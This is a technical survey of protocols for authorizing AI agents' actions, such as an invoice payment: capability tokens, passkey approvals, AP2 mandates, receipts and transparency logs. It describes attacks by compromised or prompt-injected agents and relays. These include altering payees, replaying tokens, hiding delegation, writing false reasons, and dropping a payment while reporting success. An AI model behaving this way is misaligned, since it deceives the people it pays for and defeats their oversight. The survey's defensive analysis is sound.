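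Prakash tested six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds. AIP rejects the other two, delegating too many times and leaving the stated reason blank, because its own rules forbid them. Most of the tests, such as presenting an expired token, have a fixed outcome, so the result shows that the software follows its rules but gives little information about new attacks. An agent could get past the check for a blank reason by writing a false one.

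The overhead of public-key signatures is no longer a strong objection. A token with five delegations was at most 2.4 kilobytes and took less than a millisecond to verify. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.4 milliseconds to tasks that took about 2.7 seconds.

### The Human Delegation Provenance protocol

Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, published in April, describes a signed record that starts with the human's request and grows as agents pass the task on. The issuer, a person or system that signs for the human, creates a record with three main parts:

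- The header contains the record's identifier, the times of issue and expiry, and the session in which the person made the request.
- The principal identifies the person, if necessary by a code that means nothing to outsiders.
- The scope contains the request in ordinary language and the sensitivity of the data involved. It also states whether the agent may use the network or store anything. The issuer can add lists of tools and resources and a maximum number of hops.

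For the invoice, the request might read "Pay the supplier's invoice of 4,200 euros". The scope has no separate fields for payee and amount, so software could not check the bank's instruction against it as easily as against a macaroon's restrictions.

The issuer puts the record into canonical form and signs it, producing the root signature s₀. When the orchestrator takes up the task, it submits an entry u₁ with its name, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. The payments sub-agent later submits an entry u₂. If C is the canonical form and h₁ is the orchestrator's entry with its signature attached, the next two signatures are

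s₁ = Sign(sk, C(s₀, u₁))

s₂ = Sign(sk, C(s₀, h₁, u₂))

Each signature covers all the earlier entries, so changing the orchestrator's entry would invalidate both s₁ and s₂. In the current version, only the issuer signs, using its key sk. A signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded the sub-agent's entry, but not that the sub-agent agreed to it.

Under the April design, a recipient checked seven things before acting: the version, expiry time, root signature, order of entries, entry signatures, number of hops and session. It could do this offline because it needed only the issuer's public key, the current session's identifier and the time. To add an entry, however, the agent had to contact the issuer for a signature.

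The October draft of *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) changed the protocol's purpose. It states that a record "confers no authority" and forbids services to use it in any decision about access. It also drops the expiry and session checks, because an auditor may read a record years later. Dalugoda credits the change in purpose to a reviewer, Alan Karp, who warned that a second access check beside a service's own gives attackers another way in. A bank that follows this draft cannot refuse a payment on the grounds that its record is missing or false.

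Even as an audit record, it can be incomplete. An agent can fail to submit an entry, and an orchestrator can hide what its sub-agents did by deleting the entries after its own, since the remaining signatures would still be valid. A relay gains much less by cutting the end off a capability chain, because it can recover only permissions that it or an earlier relay already held.

Dalugoda now suggests putting the human's request and each agent's summary in capability tokens, as information for auditors. They could then see where the agents' understanding of the task began to differ from the request, even if every step stayed within the permission.

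In the October draft, Dalugoda also disputes AIP's limit on delegation depth. An agent can always share its credential or carry out requests for another agent, so Dalugoda argues that a depth limit encourages agents to hide delegation instead of preventing it. Prakash's test does not address this objection, because it covers only an agent that openly adds one block too many. A depth limit can keep honest agents' chains short, but a bank should not treat it as proof that no other program was involved.

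### What a compromised relay can still do

Suppose that the orchestrator is compromised and holds the macaroon with the three restrictions.

| What the orchestrator does | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes the payee, raises the amount above 4,200 euros or waits until after 18:00 | The bank refuses the payment |
| Submits the payment twice before 18:00 | The bank pays twice unless it records which tokens it has accepted |
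| Gives a copy of the token to another program | That program can use it too, within the same restrictions |
| Drops the payment and reports success | The bank sees nothing, and the owner finds out only by checking the account |

The restrictions would also have helped against postmark-mcp. If the mail service had required a token limited to one recipient, it would have rejected the emails with the hidden second address. For this to work, the service would have had to stop accepting the ordinary API key that the tool server already held.

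A restriction constrains only the relays that receive the token after the restriction is added. If the owner's software gives the orchestrator a general token for the account, and the orchestrator adds the payee restriction after reading the invoice, the orchestrator chooses the payee. It can also keep the general token and use it later. The owner's software therefore has to set the important limits before the token reaches any relay that might be compromised.

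The software that signs the first block must be trustworthy. In Prakash's worked example, the human's system signs the authority block, which allows two tools, a budget of five dollars and a lifetime of 30 minutes. If an attacker controls that system and its key, they can write any authority block, and every later check will succeed. Tokens also cannot prevent misuse within a granted scope, a problem Prakash leaves outside the protocol.

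### Tying a token to its holder

A basic macaroon or Biscuit is a bearer token, so a model router that finds one in the traffic can use it. Holder binding prevents this by tying the token to a private key, as DPoP does for OAuth tokens. In Birgisson and colleagues' version, a restriction in the token names a public key, and each request must include a message signed with the matching private key.

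Subramanian and Sengupta's September 2026 proposal binds every token to an agent's identity. A service can send the agent a random string, which the agent signs to prove it is the intended holder. The agent's keys stay in a wallet, a separate program that the language model cannot read, so an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal them.

This protection requires each agent to have a key pair and a public record that links the agent to its key. The service must have the agent's public key and be able to reach the agent, and the random string adds an exchange of messages. An orchestrator must also identify which sub-agent will receive a token before it can bind the token to that sub-agent's key.

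As with DPoP, none of this stops a compromised agent that is the rightful holder. The wallet keeps the key secret, but the agent can still request any signature the wallet's policy allows.

### Single use and short lifetimes

To prevent repeated payments, the bank can accept each token once and record its identifier until the token expires. If it accepted 100 payments a second and tokens lasted an hour, it would have to store 360,000 identifiers. Every server that accepts payments would need the same list, or a relay could submit a copy of the token to each server. A genuine retry after a lost reply would also look like a second use, so the bank would need to return the first result instead of refusing the request.

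To detect reuse, the bank has to track the original token, because any holder can change the final tag or signature by adding a harmless restriction. A macaroon's identifier stays the same however many restrictions relays add. But if the bank allows only one use per identifier, an orchestrator cannot divide one permission among several sub-agents that each need to make a payment.

Giving tokens a short lifetime requires no shared list. Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons that could last only seconds, and Prakash recommends less than an hour. A relay can still replay an AIP token until it expires. Short-lived tokens also interrupt longer tasks, because the agent has to get a new one from the issuer or, if the issuer requires it, from the person.

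### Revocation and offline checking

An owner who cancels the invoice payment at noon needs the bank to reject a token that remains valid until 18:00. A bank that checks only the token's signatures and expiry time has no way to learn of the cancellation. If it instead downloads a list of cancelled tokens at intervals of Δ, a cancelled token that still has time L left can remain usable for up to

min(Δ, L)

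With hourly updates, a payment could go through almost an hour after the owner cancelled it. Checking a central list before each payment removes most of this delay, but payments then depend on the list being available.

The designs differ in how precisely an issuer can cancel tokens. A service that stores a macaroon's root key in a database can cancel the macaroon and everything derived from it by deleting the key. In Biscuit, each block's signature also serves as a revocation identifier, so an issuer could cancel every token derived from the first block, or only those that contain a particular later block.

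Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" when services check tokens purely offline. They prefer an online check and consider its delay acceptable in most cases. In their example, a coordinating agent plans a holiday with a budget of 5,000 dollars and lets a flight agent reserve seats for up to 1,500. Once the user approves the plan, the coordinator cancels the reservation tokens and issues new ones that let the agents spend exact amounts. If the user cancels the coordinator's own token, a booking service that checks the chain will refuse the other agents too.

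Dalugoda describes a competing design, the Intent Provenance Protocol, in which agents check a registry for cancelled permissions every five seconds by default and are advised to check again just before a high-stakes action. A compromised agent could ignore the registry and send the payment anyway, so the bank would have to check it too. If the registry is unreachable, an agent that follows the protocol must stop unless its token includes a grace period, during which it can still use a cancelled permission.

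## The case for a human signature on each action

The owner can also sign the exact payment on their phone, instead of granting a permission that software later turns into a payment. The bank checks the signature before it moves the money. The relays can still block the payment, but any change they make to it invalidates the signature. The bank needs the owner's public key and a record of the approvals it has already accepted, but it doesn't need to know which relays handled the request or what code they ran.

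A signature on each action gives a compromised relay fewer options than a capability token does. The holder of the macaroon with three restrictions can choose any amount up to 4,200 euros and any time before 18:00. A signature on one payment leaves nothing to choose, so a model router that copies the approval can use it only to make the payment the owner wanted, and only once. An agent under an attacker's control can't produce the approval because it doesn't hold the owner's key. In the inbox example, the owner would reject the payment requested in the hidden text on their phone, provided they noticed the unfamiliar account.

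### How a passkey signs the invoice payment

A passkey is a key pair that a device creates for one website or service. The private key stays on the device, often in secure hardware. People normally use passkeys to sign in. The service sends a random string, called a challenge, and the device signs it under a web standard called WebAuthn. Ganesan (2026) explains in *Agent Authenticator* that the signature also covers two flags that record whether a person was present and whether the device verified them, for example with a fingerprint or PIN.

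To approve an action, the device signs a digest in place of the random string. Existing phones and security keys can do this without modification. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, sets out such a procedure in an individual internet-draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body and that carries no endorsement from it. For the invoice, the steps would be:

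1. The agent proposes the payment as a structured record a, which contains the supplier's account, the amount and the time of the request. Software puts a into canonical form and computes its digest, h = H(C(a)), with the hash function SHA-256.
2. The software builds an approval record c. It contains h, the owner's identifier, a new random number n of at least 128 bits, and an expiry time, which is 15 minutes away in Schrock's example.
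3. The owner's phone shows the payee and the amount. The owner confirms with a fingerprint, and the passkey signs the digest H(C(c)).
4. The payment, the approval record and the signature travel through the relays to the bank.
5. The bank computes the digest of the payment it received and compares it with h. It then checks the signature with the owner's public key, confirms that the phone verified the owner, and checks the expiry time.
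6. The bank looks up n. If n is new, the bank records it and pays. If not, it refuses.

Suppose the tool server replaces the supplier's account number. The bank computes a digest h′ that differs from h, and refuses the payment. The tool server could also write h′ into the approval record, but that changes the record's digest, so the signature no longer matches. It would need the private key to produce a valid signature, and that key never left the phone. If it signs with its own key, the bank finds that the key doesn't belong to the owner.

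| What a compromised relay does | Result at the bank |
|---|---|
| Changes the account number or the amount | The digests differ, and the bank refuses |
| Changes the payment and the approval record to match | The signature check fails |
| Submits the approved payment twice | The bank has already recorded n and refuses the second |
| Holds the payment back until the approval expires | The bank refuses |
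| Drops the payment and reports success | The bank sees nothing |
| Sends a different payment to the phone for approval | The bank pays if the owner approves it |

The last row shows the main gap. The signature proves only that the owner approved whatever the phone displayed, so a signature alone would not have stopped the clipboard program in the fake exchange tools.

Signing also restricts what honest relays can do. A tool server normally translates the instruction into the bank's format, but a translated instruction has a different digest. The bank must either understand the format the owner signed or compare its own instruction with the signed record field by field. Schrock's example stores the amount as text, not as a number, so "4200" and "4200.00" would also produce different digests, even in canonical form. Such a mismatch could make the bank refuse a genuine payment, but not accept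 a false one.

### The precedent in European payment rules

European payment rules already tie a payer's approval to one payment. They require strong customer authentication, which checks the payer's identity, and for online payments they link that check to the details of the transaction, a requirement called dynamic linking. According to the glossary in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, dynamic linking ensures that the payer explicitly consents to details such as the amount and the payee. An approval of 4,200 euros to the supplier therefore doesn't cover another amount or account.

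The precedent shows that effect binding is workable for ordinary bank customers, but it covers a narrow case. A payment has two details that matter most, and a person can read them in a few seconds. For a change to a company's software or the deletion of a database, someone first has to decide which details the approval must fix.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, in 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. That month the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced that it would develop standards for agents' payments from AP2 and a similar contribution from Mastercard. According to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the group's payments working group will evaluate both and develop them further, so the eventual standard may differ from version 0.2.

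AP2 divides the work among five roles. A shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the purchase. A merchant sells the goods, a credential provider such as a digital wallet supplies the means of payment, and a payment processor handles the merchant's side of the transaction. The fifth role is the trusted surface, a screen that shows the person what they are approving. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars language models from running the trusted surface and requires every role to perform its checks in ordinary, predictable code. The protocol's designers consider prompt injection impossible to prevent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

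A mandate in AP2 is a signed statement of what the person or the agent authorizes. The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the payment mandate covers how it pays. Either kind can be closed, fixing one exact purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed checkout mandate | The exact order, as the merchant signed it | The person's side if present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
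| Closed payment mandate | Payee, amount and means of payment | The person's side if present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, payment processor and, if involved, the card network |
| Open checkout mandate | Permitted merchants and goods | The person's side | Merchant |
| Open payment mandate | Limits such as payees, amounts, dates and a total budget | The person's side | Credential provider, payment processor and, if involved, the card network |

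When the person is present, the merchant first signs the complete order J. Both closed mandates contain its digest H(J), so attaching a payment mandate to a different order creates a detectable mismatch. The digest also protects privacy, because the payment companies can verify the link without seeing the goods. A company could still guess the order by computing the digests of likely ones, so AP2 requires the merchant's signature to contain randomness.

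The table's wording is "the person's side" because the signing key doesn't have to belong to the person. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer that the merchant trusts gives the person a digital credential, and the trusted surface uses it to sign. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the purchase to the person and signs with its own key. The documentation mentions a third arrangement, a passkey that the merchant trusts directly, only as a future possibility.

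If the agent's provider signs with its own key, the merchant receives the provider's statement that the person agreed, not a signature that only the person could have made. A hijacked provider could issue mandates for purchases nobody approved. Schrock's draft has a category for keys that a service operator holds for the approver, and advises recipients to treat signatures made with them as the operator's assertion. The same caution applies to this arrangement in AP2.

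AP2 doesn't yet fit the invoice example well. The supplier would have to sign the order in AP2's format, and an emailed invoice has no such signature. AP2's documentation also lists support for real-time bank transfers as planned, to follow support for cards.

### Purchases while the person is away

A person may ask an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price falls below 100 dollars, and nobody can sign that exact purchase in advance. In this case the person approves open mandates on the trusted surface and leaves. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set out what follows:

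1. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them.
2. The agent finds the shoes, and the merchant signs the order.
3. The agent creates closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own private key. Each closed mandate also contains the digest of the open mandate it relies on.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check both signatures and confirm that the purchase stays within the person's limits.

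A merchant that finds a limit it doesn't recognise must treat the limit as violated. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

In this mode, the human signs the limits and the agent signs the purchase. A relay that holds neither key still can't alter the order, but a compromised shopping agent can buy anything the limits allow, just as the holder of a capability token can do anything the token allows.

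### Replay and single use in AP2

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied AP2 at eBay before version 0.2 appeared. They found that the specification gave mandates signatures and expiry times but did not require anyone to ensure that a mandate could be used only once. It also did not firmly tie a mandate to the intended merchant at the time of payment. An attacker could copy a valid mandate from a debugging log and submit it again. Agents could cause the same harm without an attacker, because they automatically retry requests that seem to have failed.

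Lan and colleagues propose a verifier that stands between agents and the merchant or payment provider. For each request it computes

H(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

where ‖ means joining the values together, and compares the result with a digest inside the signed mandate. This exposes a mandate that someone has redirected to another merchant. The verifier then looks up the mandate's random number and records it in a single operation, so that two simultaneous requests can't both succeed. As with single-use capability tokens, it has to keep the number only until the mandate expires, so its memory depends on how busy the system is, not on how many payments it has ever handled.

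In simulations, the proposed verifier stopped all of the attacks, while one that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none. The set-up made this result almost inevitable, since the simpler verifier couldn't detect reuse. Testing the context digest and the single-use number separately was more informative, and showed that both are necessary. The digest can't detect a second identical payment to the same merchant, and the single-use number can't detect a mandate that an attacker redirects before its first use. The added delay averaged about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, so speed is not a serious objection, although the tests used a mock-up of the merchant's system.

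Aviv and colleagues report that version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against replay. A closed payment mandate now names the payee and contains the digest of the order, which prevents the redirection that Lan and colleagues described. The new version is less strict about a compromised agent that signs several purchases under one open mandate. It forbids the shopping agent to sign another purchase until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, but it permits payment companies to reject overlapping mandates and does not require them to.

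The protocol therefore relies mainly on a program that its designers count as a potential attacker. They suggest that ordinary code, not the language model, check each mandate before the agent's key signs it. This would help against prompt injection, which affects only the model, but not against an attacker who had hijacked the shopping agent's software and could remove the check. In that case, a credential provider would have to keep its own record of used mandates, as the bank does in the invoice example.

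Evidence from real use is missing. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine in 2026 and built their own.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's design, published in November 2026, uses two flags in every signed request to convey what AP2 conveys through different mandates. One flag indicates whether the agent is acting within its mandate, and the other indicates whether a person has approved this specific action. A service can therefore accept the first flag for routine requests and require the second for serious ones.

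The Agent Authenticator is a program that runs apart from the agent and keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware. The person uses an ordinary passkey to sign a mandate, which names the agent's key, the services it may use, the permitted actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. The owner's mandate might let the agent read the account's transactions but require fresh approval for every payment.

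When the agent asks to pay the invoice, the authenticator checks the mandate and sends a summary of the payment to the owner's phone. The owner's passkey signs a digest that covers the payment, the bank's name and a fresh challenge from the bank, so the approval works only for that payment at that bank. The process is the same whether the agent runs on the owner's laptop or in a data centre.

The receiving service itself checks its own name, the challenge, the agent's signature, the mandate and, where the mandate requires it, the human approval. Ganesan lets the service hand policy decisions to an identity provider, but not the cryptographic checks. After these checks, the service issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key, which the agent uses to act. The token has to be as specific as the approval, because if it allowed payments in general, a compromised agent could obtain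 approval for one payment and make another.

Ganesan has not built the full system and reports no measurements. After comparing the design with five real incidents, Ganesan judges that it would have blocked three and contained two, but has not tested this. One of the three was a worm that stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to spread through npm. It could not have kept spreading if every release had needed a maintainer's passkey. npm's staged publishing is based on the same reasoning.

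### EP Authorization Receipts

The July 2026 version of Schrock's EMILIA Protocol (EP) requires a separate approval for each high-risk action instead of relying on a standing mandate. The signed record identifies the exact action and the version of the organisation's policy that applies. The company behind the draft aims it at organisations, where one signature is often not enough. In its example, an agent proposes a wire transfer of $2.4 million, and the policy requires two approvers. They must be different people who sign separately, and neither may have proposed the transfer. A refusal is also signed and final, so an agent can't revive a rejected request.

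The draft distinguishes approvals by who holds the key. It recommends passkeys on the approver's own device, and also accepts keys stored in ordinary software, which provide less assurance. If the operator of the approval service holds the key, a compromised operator could fabricate approvals.

Even with passkeys, someone has to keep a list of which public key belongs to which approver. An operator in charge of that list could register its own key under the finance director's name, and every later check would succeed. Schrock therefore requires the organisation, not the operator, to sign the list. The receipt still proves only that a registered key signed the action, so whoever registers the key has to link it to a particular person.

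Computer-checked formal models of the protocol show that an approval can't be used twice and that nobody can approve their own request. Schrock states that these proofs don't cover a compromised machine or a misleading screen. Outsiders can later verify a receipt without contacting anyone, whereas the related Delegation Receipts require access to a log. But someone checking a receipt offline can't tell whether the organisation has since revoked the approver's key.

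### Who checks the signature

A signature protects the payment only if someone checks it before the money moves, and the four designs put that check in different places.

| Design | Whose signature covers the exact action | Who checks it before the action |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, person present | The person's credential or the agent's provider | The merchant and the payment companies |
| AP2, person away | The agent, within limits signed earlier | The merchant and the payment companies |
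| Lan and colleagues' verifier | The signer of the existing mandate | A gateway in front of the merchant or payment provider |
| Agent Authenticator | The agent, and the person for listed actions | The service that receives the request |
| EP Authorization Receipts | One or more human approvers | The executing system, a gateway or nobody, depending on the deployment |

Schrock ranks the three classes of EP deployment by strength. In the strongest, the bank verifies the approval and refuses to pay without it, so an attacker would have to control the bank to get around the check. In the middle one, a gateway between the agent and the bank's credential checks the approval. This stops agent errors and prompt injection, but whoever controls the gateway's code can bypass it. In the weakest, the payment goes ahead regardless, and the receipt serves only as evidence. The draft forbids companies from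 advertising a stronger class than they have deployed.

Only the strongest class delivers the full benefit of the signature. A gateway that verifies a valid signature and then sends the bank an ordinary request with a bearer token is itself a relay, and the bank could not detect whether the gateway had changed the account number. Lan and colleagues openly accept this risk by treating their verifier as part of the trusted payment infrastructure. AP2 places the check closer to the end of the path, although merchants and payment companies may delegate it to a supplier.

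### Which actions need a signature

Supporters of signatures argue that most of an agent's calls don't need one. This matters because an agent may make hundreds of calls in an afternoon, more than anyone could sign. When an agent handles an invoice, for example, reading it, drafting a plan and passing the task to a sub-agent don't change the bank account, so only the payment needs the owner's signature. Schrock therefore reserves signatures for operations that are hard to undo, such as releasing payments, changing a payee's details, replacing the credentials of live systems and deleting data.

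For frequent actions with real consequences, supporters propose that a person sign a set of limits once and be asked again only when an action would fall outside them. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for the company ChainIT, describes such a scheme for payments. An authorized person approves certain payees, purposes and maximum amounts, and the agent can make payments within those limits on its own. If a payment involves a new payee, a changed destination, a higher amount or an irreversible payment method, a person must approve the digest of that exact transaction with a biometric check.

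ChainIT's protocol also reserves part of the budget before authorizing each payment. This would stop two sub-agents from each spending the same 4,200 euros, which plain capability tokens would allow. A single-use credential then authorizes the transaction, and the software that connects to the payment network checks the credential at the last moment. ChainIT sells this service, and its white paper describes an architecture but reports no test results.

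A compromised relay must also not be able to decide which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the orchestrator chose when to ask the owner, a hijacked orchestrator would never ask. Ganesan avoids this by putting the list of actions that need approval in the mandate the person signs, where the receiving service can read it. In EP's strongest class, the bank refuses any listed payment that arrives without an approval. AP2 also lets the recipient decide. A merchant that can't confirm that an order fits the person's limits can return an error, and the agent must then either bring the person back to approve the exact purchase or use an ordinary checkout.

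## The case for public logs of authorizations

The four approaches described so far try to stop a bad payment before the bank makes it, but none can stop every kind of misuse. For example, if a thief gets the owner's private key, every signature check at the bank succeeds. Supporters of public logs want to make such misuse impossible to hide. Each authorization would go into a record that can only grow and that no relay can rewrite. The owner could then find an authorization they never gave, and an investigator could see whose key signed it.

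The bank can't tell that an authorization is false if its signature is valid. The owner would know at once, but never sees the authorization. A public log lets the owner see what the bank received.

The company that builds and runs an AI agent often holds the only record of what a person authorized. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) points out that a regulator investigating the agent then depends on logs controlled by the company under investigation. An independent record also protects honest companies. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can "frame" a signer for a statement it didn't make, as long as the signer keeps control of its keys.

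### How a log proves what it contains

A Merkle tree lets a log prove its contents with much less data than a full copy, which matters because a bank can't download a million entries for each payment. The log computes a digest of each entry, combines neighbouring digests in pairs, and repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. Any change to an entry changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries.

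Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, gives the two formulas that public certificate logs use:

L(x) = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ x) for an entry x

N(a, b) = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b) for a pair of digests a and b

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of digests as an entry. Suppose the log has eight entries, x₁ to x₈, and the owner's authorization is x₆. Let P be the combined digest of the first four entries, and let

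Q = N(L(x₅), L(x₆))

R = N(L(x₇), L(x₈))

The root is then N(P, N(Q, R)).

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For x₆, it consists of L(x₅), R and P. The bank computes L(x₆) from its own copy of the authorization and combines it with L(x₅) to get Q. It then combines Q with R and P and compares the result with the signed root. A proof for a log of eight entries needs three digests, and each doubling of the log adds one, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

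A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the owner's software saved the root N(P, Q) when the log had six entries. The log now sends P, Q and R. The software checks that N(P, Q) equals the saved root and that N(P, N(Q, R)) equals the new root. If the operator had changed x₂ since then, no value of P would pass both checks. For a million entries, this proof needs at most 21 digests, or 672 bytes.

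Several proposals for agents use a hash chain, a simpler structure in which each entry contains the digest of the previous one. Changing an entry in the middle breaks the chain, but a reader has to check every later entry to confirm that an old one is still part of the chain.

### What public logs have caught

Certificate Transparency has the longest track record. It is a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. The companies that issue certificates submit them to one or more logs and receive signed timestamps in return. A browser can't recognise a certificate that the issuer should never have signed, but the website's owner can find it by watching the logs. In September 2015, Google found through the logs that Thawte, an issuer owned by Symantec, had signed a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested.

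The case closely resembles a false payment authorization, because the signature was genuine and only the party named in the document could tell something was wrong. Google also knew which name to search for and had staff to do it, but the owner of a small company may have neither advantage.

Sigstore records signatures on open-source software in a public log called Rekor. In the Red Hat attack of June 2026, the signed build records still named the temporary branch after the attacker had deleted it, but npm had already published the packages.

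Farley lists a proof of concept that places agents' receipts in Rekor. An entry there would show that a receipt existed at a certain time, so a company couldn't backdate an approval written after a disputed action.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which became an internet standard in June 2026. It extends the method of Certificate Transparency to any signed statement:

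1. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which runs the log.
2. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy. The policy must itself be in the log, so that auditors can repeat the check.
3. The service adds the statement and returns a receipt, which contains an inclusion proof signed by the service.
4. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service.

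The standard's use cases all concern software, and it is too new to have a track record like Certificate Transparency's. The IETF working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, already includes an individual draft on receipts for agents. According to another individual draft, IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), no standard yet defines a portable, unchangeable record of what an agent did with a person's credential.

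### Receipts signed before the agent starts

Nelson's Delegation Receipt Protocol, an individual internet-draft from June 2026, puts the person's authorization in a log before the agent can act. For the invoice, the process would be:

1. The operator shows the owner the instructions it will give the agent, along with proposed permissions, prohibitions and a time window.
2. The owner reviews them and signs the canonical form of the whole record, which includes a digest of the operator's instructions. A passkey is one way to sign.
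3. The owner's software submits the signed receipt to an append-only log.
4. The log adds a timestamp from a separate time service and returns an inclusion proof.
5. The agent may start only after it has confirmed the proof.

Each permission pairs an operation with a resource, such as reading email, and the draft forbids ordinary language in permissions. The agent must refuse anything not on the list. Prohibitions apply whatever the operator later tells the agent. Nelson also describes a way to draft the permissions by watching the agent in a test run.

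The digest of the instructions is the most distinctive part. If the operator later told the agent to favour a different supplier, the new instructions would not match the digest the owner signed, and the operator couldn't alter the logged receipt to hide the difference. But someone has to compare the digest with the instructions the agent really receives, and a dishonest operator could supply the old text for the comparison. As a remedy, Nelson proposes remote attestation of the model's instructions and settings, which is optional in the draft's standard version.

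The draft specifies 15 checks before every action, some of which apply only if the receipt contains the relevant field. These are the main ones:

| Check | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Revocation | The owner has cancelled the receipt |
| Signature | Someone has changed the receipt since it was signed |
| Time window | The receipt has expired or is not yet valid |
| Permissions and prohibitions | The action is not on the list, or a prohibition covers it |
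| Operator's instructions | They no longer match the signed digest |
| Reuse | The same receipt has already appeared in this session |
| Tool descriptions (optional) | A description has changed since the owner signed |
| Source of the instruction (optional) | The request came from a source the owner did not list, such as an email |
| Parent receipt (sub-agents only) | The sub-agent's permission exceeds the one it came from |

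The source check could stop the payment in the inbox example, but it runs only on actions labelled with the source of the instruction, so an unlabelled action passes. The agent's own software would also have to label the hidden request correctly.

Some of the published checks are inconsistent. The receipt format can include limits on details such as an amount, but the algorithm never compares those limits with the action, so a receipt that permits payments could cover a payment of any size. The draft's sample receipt allows the agent to write to a calendar but also contains a general ban on writing, which would block the calendar entry. Taken literally, the reuse check would stop an agent after its first action in a session, although another passage says that it blocks only simultaneous use.

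### The agent checks itself

Nelson assigns all of these checks to the agent. This works against an operator who changes the instructions while the agent's software remains uncompromised. It doesn't work against a hijacked agent, which Nelson concedes could get the verifier's permission and then ignore the limits.

To close this gap, the draft adds two layers. The agent runs in an enclave whose measurement appears in the receipt, and a program in the core of the operating system blocks any file access, network connection or program launch outside the permitted scope. Nelson considers the system complete only with both layers. The prototype from Nelson's company passes 1,305 tests but still simulates the hardware attestation in software. In April, Nelson wrote that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party", but the June version claims only that it reduces reliance on the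 operator.

The bank could also run some of the checks on a receipt. It can verify the signature, dates, permissions and any cancellation, but it doesn't see the operator's instructions or the tool descriptions.

The bank would also need to know the owner's public key from a source other than the receipt. Nelson's algorithm verifies the signature with the key inside the receipt, so an operator could write a receipt in the owner's name, sign it with a new key and pass the check. Farley's draft forbids verifiers to trust an enclosed key without outside confirmation. It calls a signature checked only against an enclosed key "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance.

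### Sub-receipts and offline checks

An orchestrator can use a sub-receipt to hand part of the task to a sub-agent without a new signature from the owner. The sub-receipt identifies its parent receipt, stays within the parent's time window and keeps the parent's full list of denied actions. The default limit is three hand-offs.

A sub-receipt must also permit strictly fewer actions than its parent, whereas a capability token can pass on the same permission. In the invoice example, an orchestrator that may read invoices and make payments can give the payments sub-agent permission only to pay the supplier. The sub-agent then can't issue the tool server a sub-receipt for that payment, because that sub-receipt would permit the same action as its parent.

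The orchestrator is supposed to sign a statement that links the two receipts, but the algorithm checks that signature only if the sub-receipt contains one. A verifier that followed the algorithm exactly would therefore accept a sub-receipt without the link. Cancelling the parent receipt also leaves its sub-receipts valid unless the owner chooses to cancel them too.

In the protocol's offline mode, the verifier runs every check except the one for revocation, and its result must state that it skipped that check. A receipt can forbid offline use, which Nelson recommends for high-stakes tasks. Elsewhere, the draft says that an agent must not act if it can't verify whether the receipt is still in force. Applied strictly, that rule would allow offline mode only with a recent copy of the revocation list, by default no more than an hour old.

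### Records held by one operator

A company can keep its own signed records and show them to an auditor when necessary. This is easier to deploy than a public log and exposes less information, but the company decides what the auditor sees.

Mandato, which Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, presented in August, is a proxy between agents and tool servers. A person or organisation signs a mandate that lists permitted tools, limits on their arguments and the calls that need human confirmation. The proxy compares each call with the mandate, blocks those that don't conform, and records every decision. If rᵢ is the record of the i-th decision, its link in the hash chain is

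hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

The proxy periodically computes a Merkle root over a batch of records and gets a timestamp for it from an outside service. If the operator later changes the batch, its root will no longer match the timestamped one. Under European Union law, a timestamp from an officially qualified provider would also give the record a legal presumption of integrity.

The operator can still remove a record before the next timestamp. If the proxy obtained a timestamp every hour on the hour, a record made at 12:10 would have no outside protection until 13:00. Racioppi acknowledges this weakness and suggests shorter intervals or a second signature from another party.

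Mandato has one advantage over a log that depends on voluntary submissions. Tool servers accept connections only from Mandato's proxy, so an agent can't reach them without leaving a record. Racioppi plans to test whether every call has a record even after crashes and restarts, but the system is still being built and has no results.

Farley's decision receipts work at a similar point on the path. A gateway evaluates a call and signs a receipt that records the tool, the decision and, optionally, a digest of the policy it applied. Each receipt can also include a digest of the previous one. If the gateway's operator removes a receipt from the middle, the digest in the next receipt no longer matches the one before it, but if the operator removes only the most recent receipts, the rest still verify.

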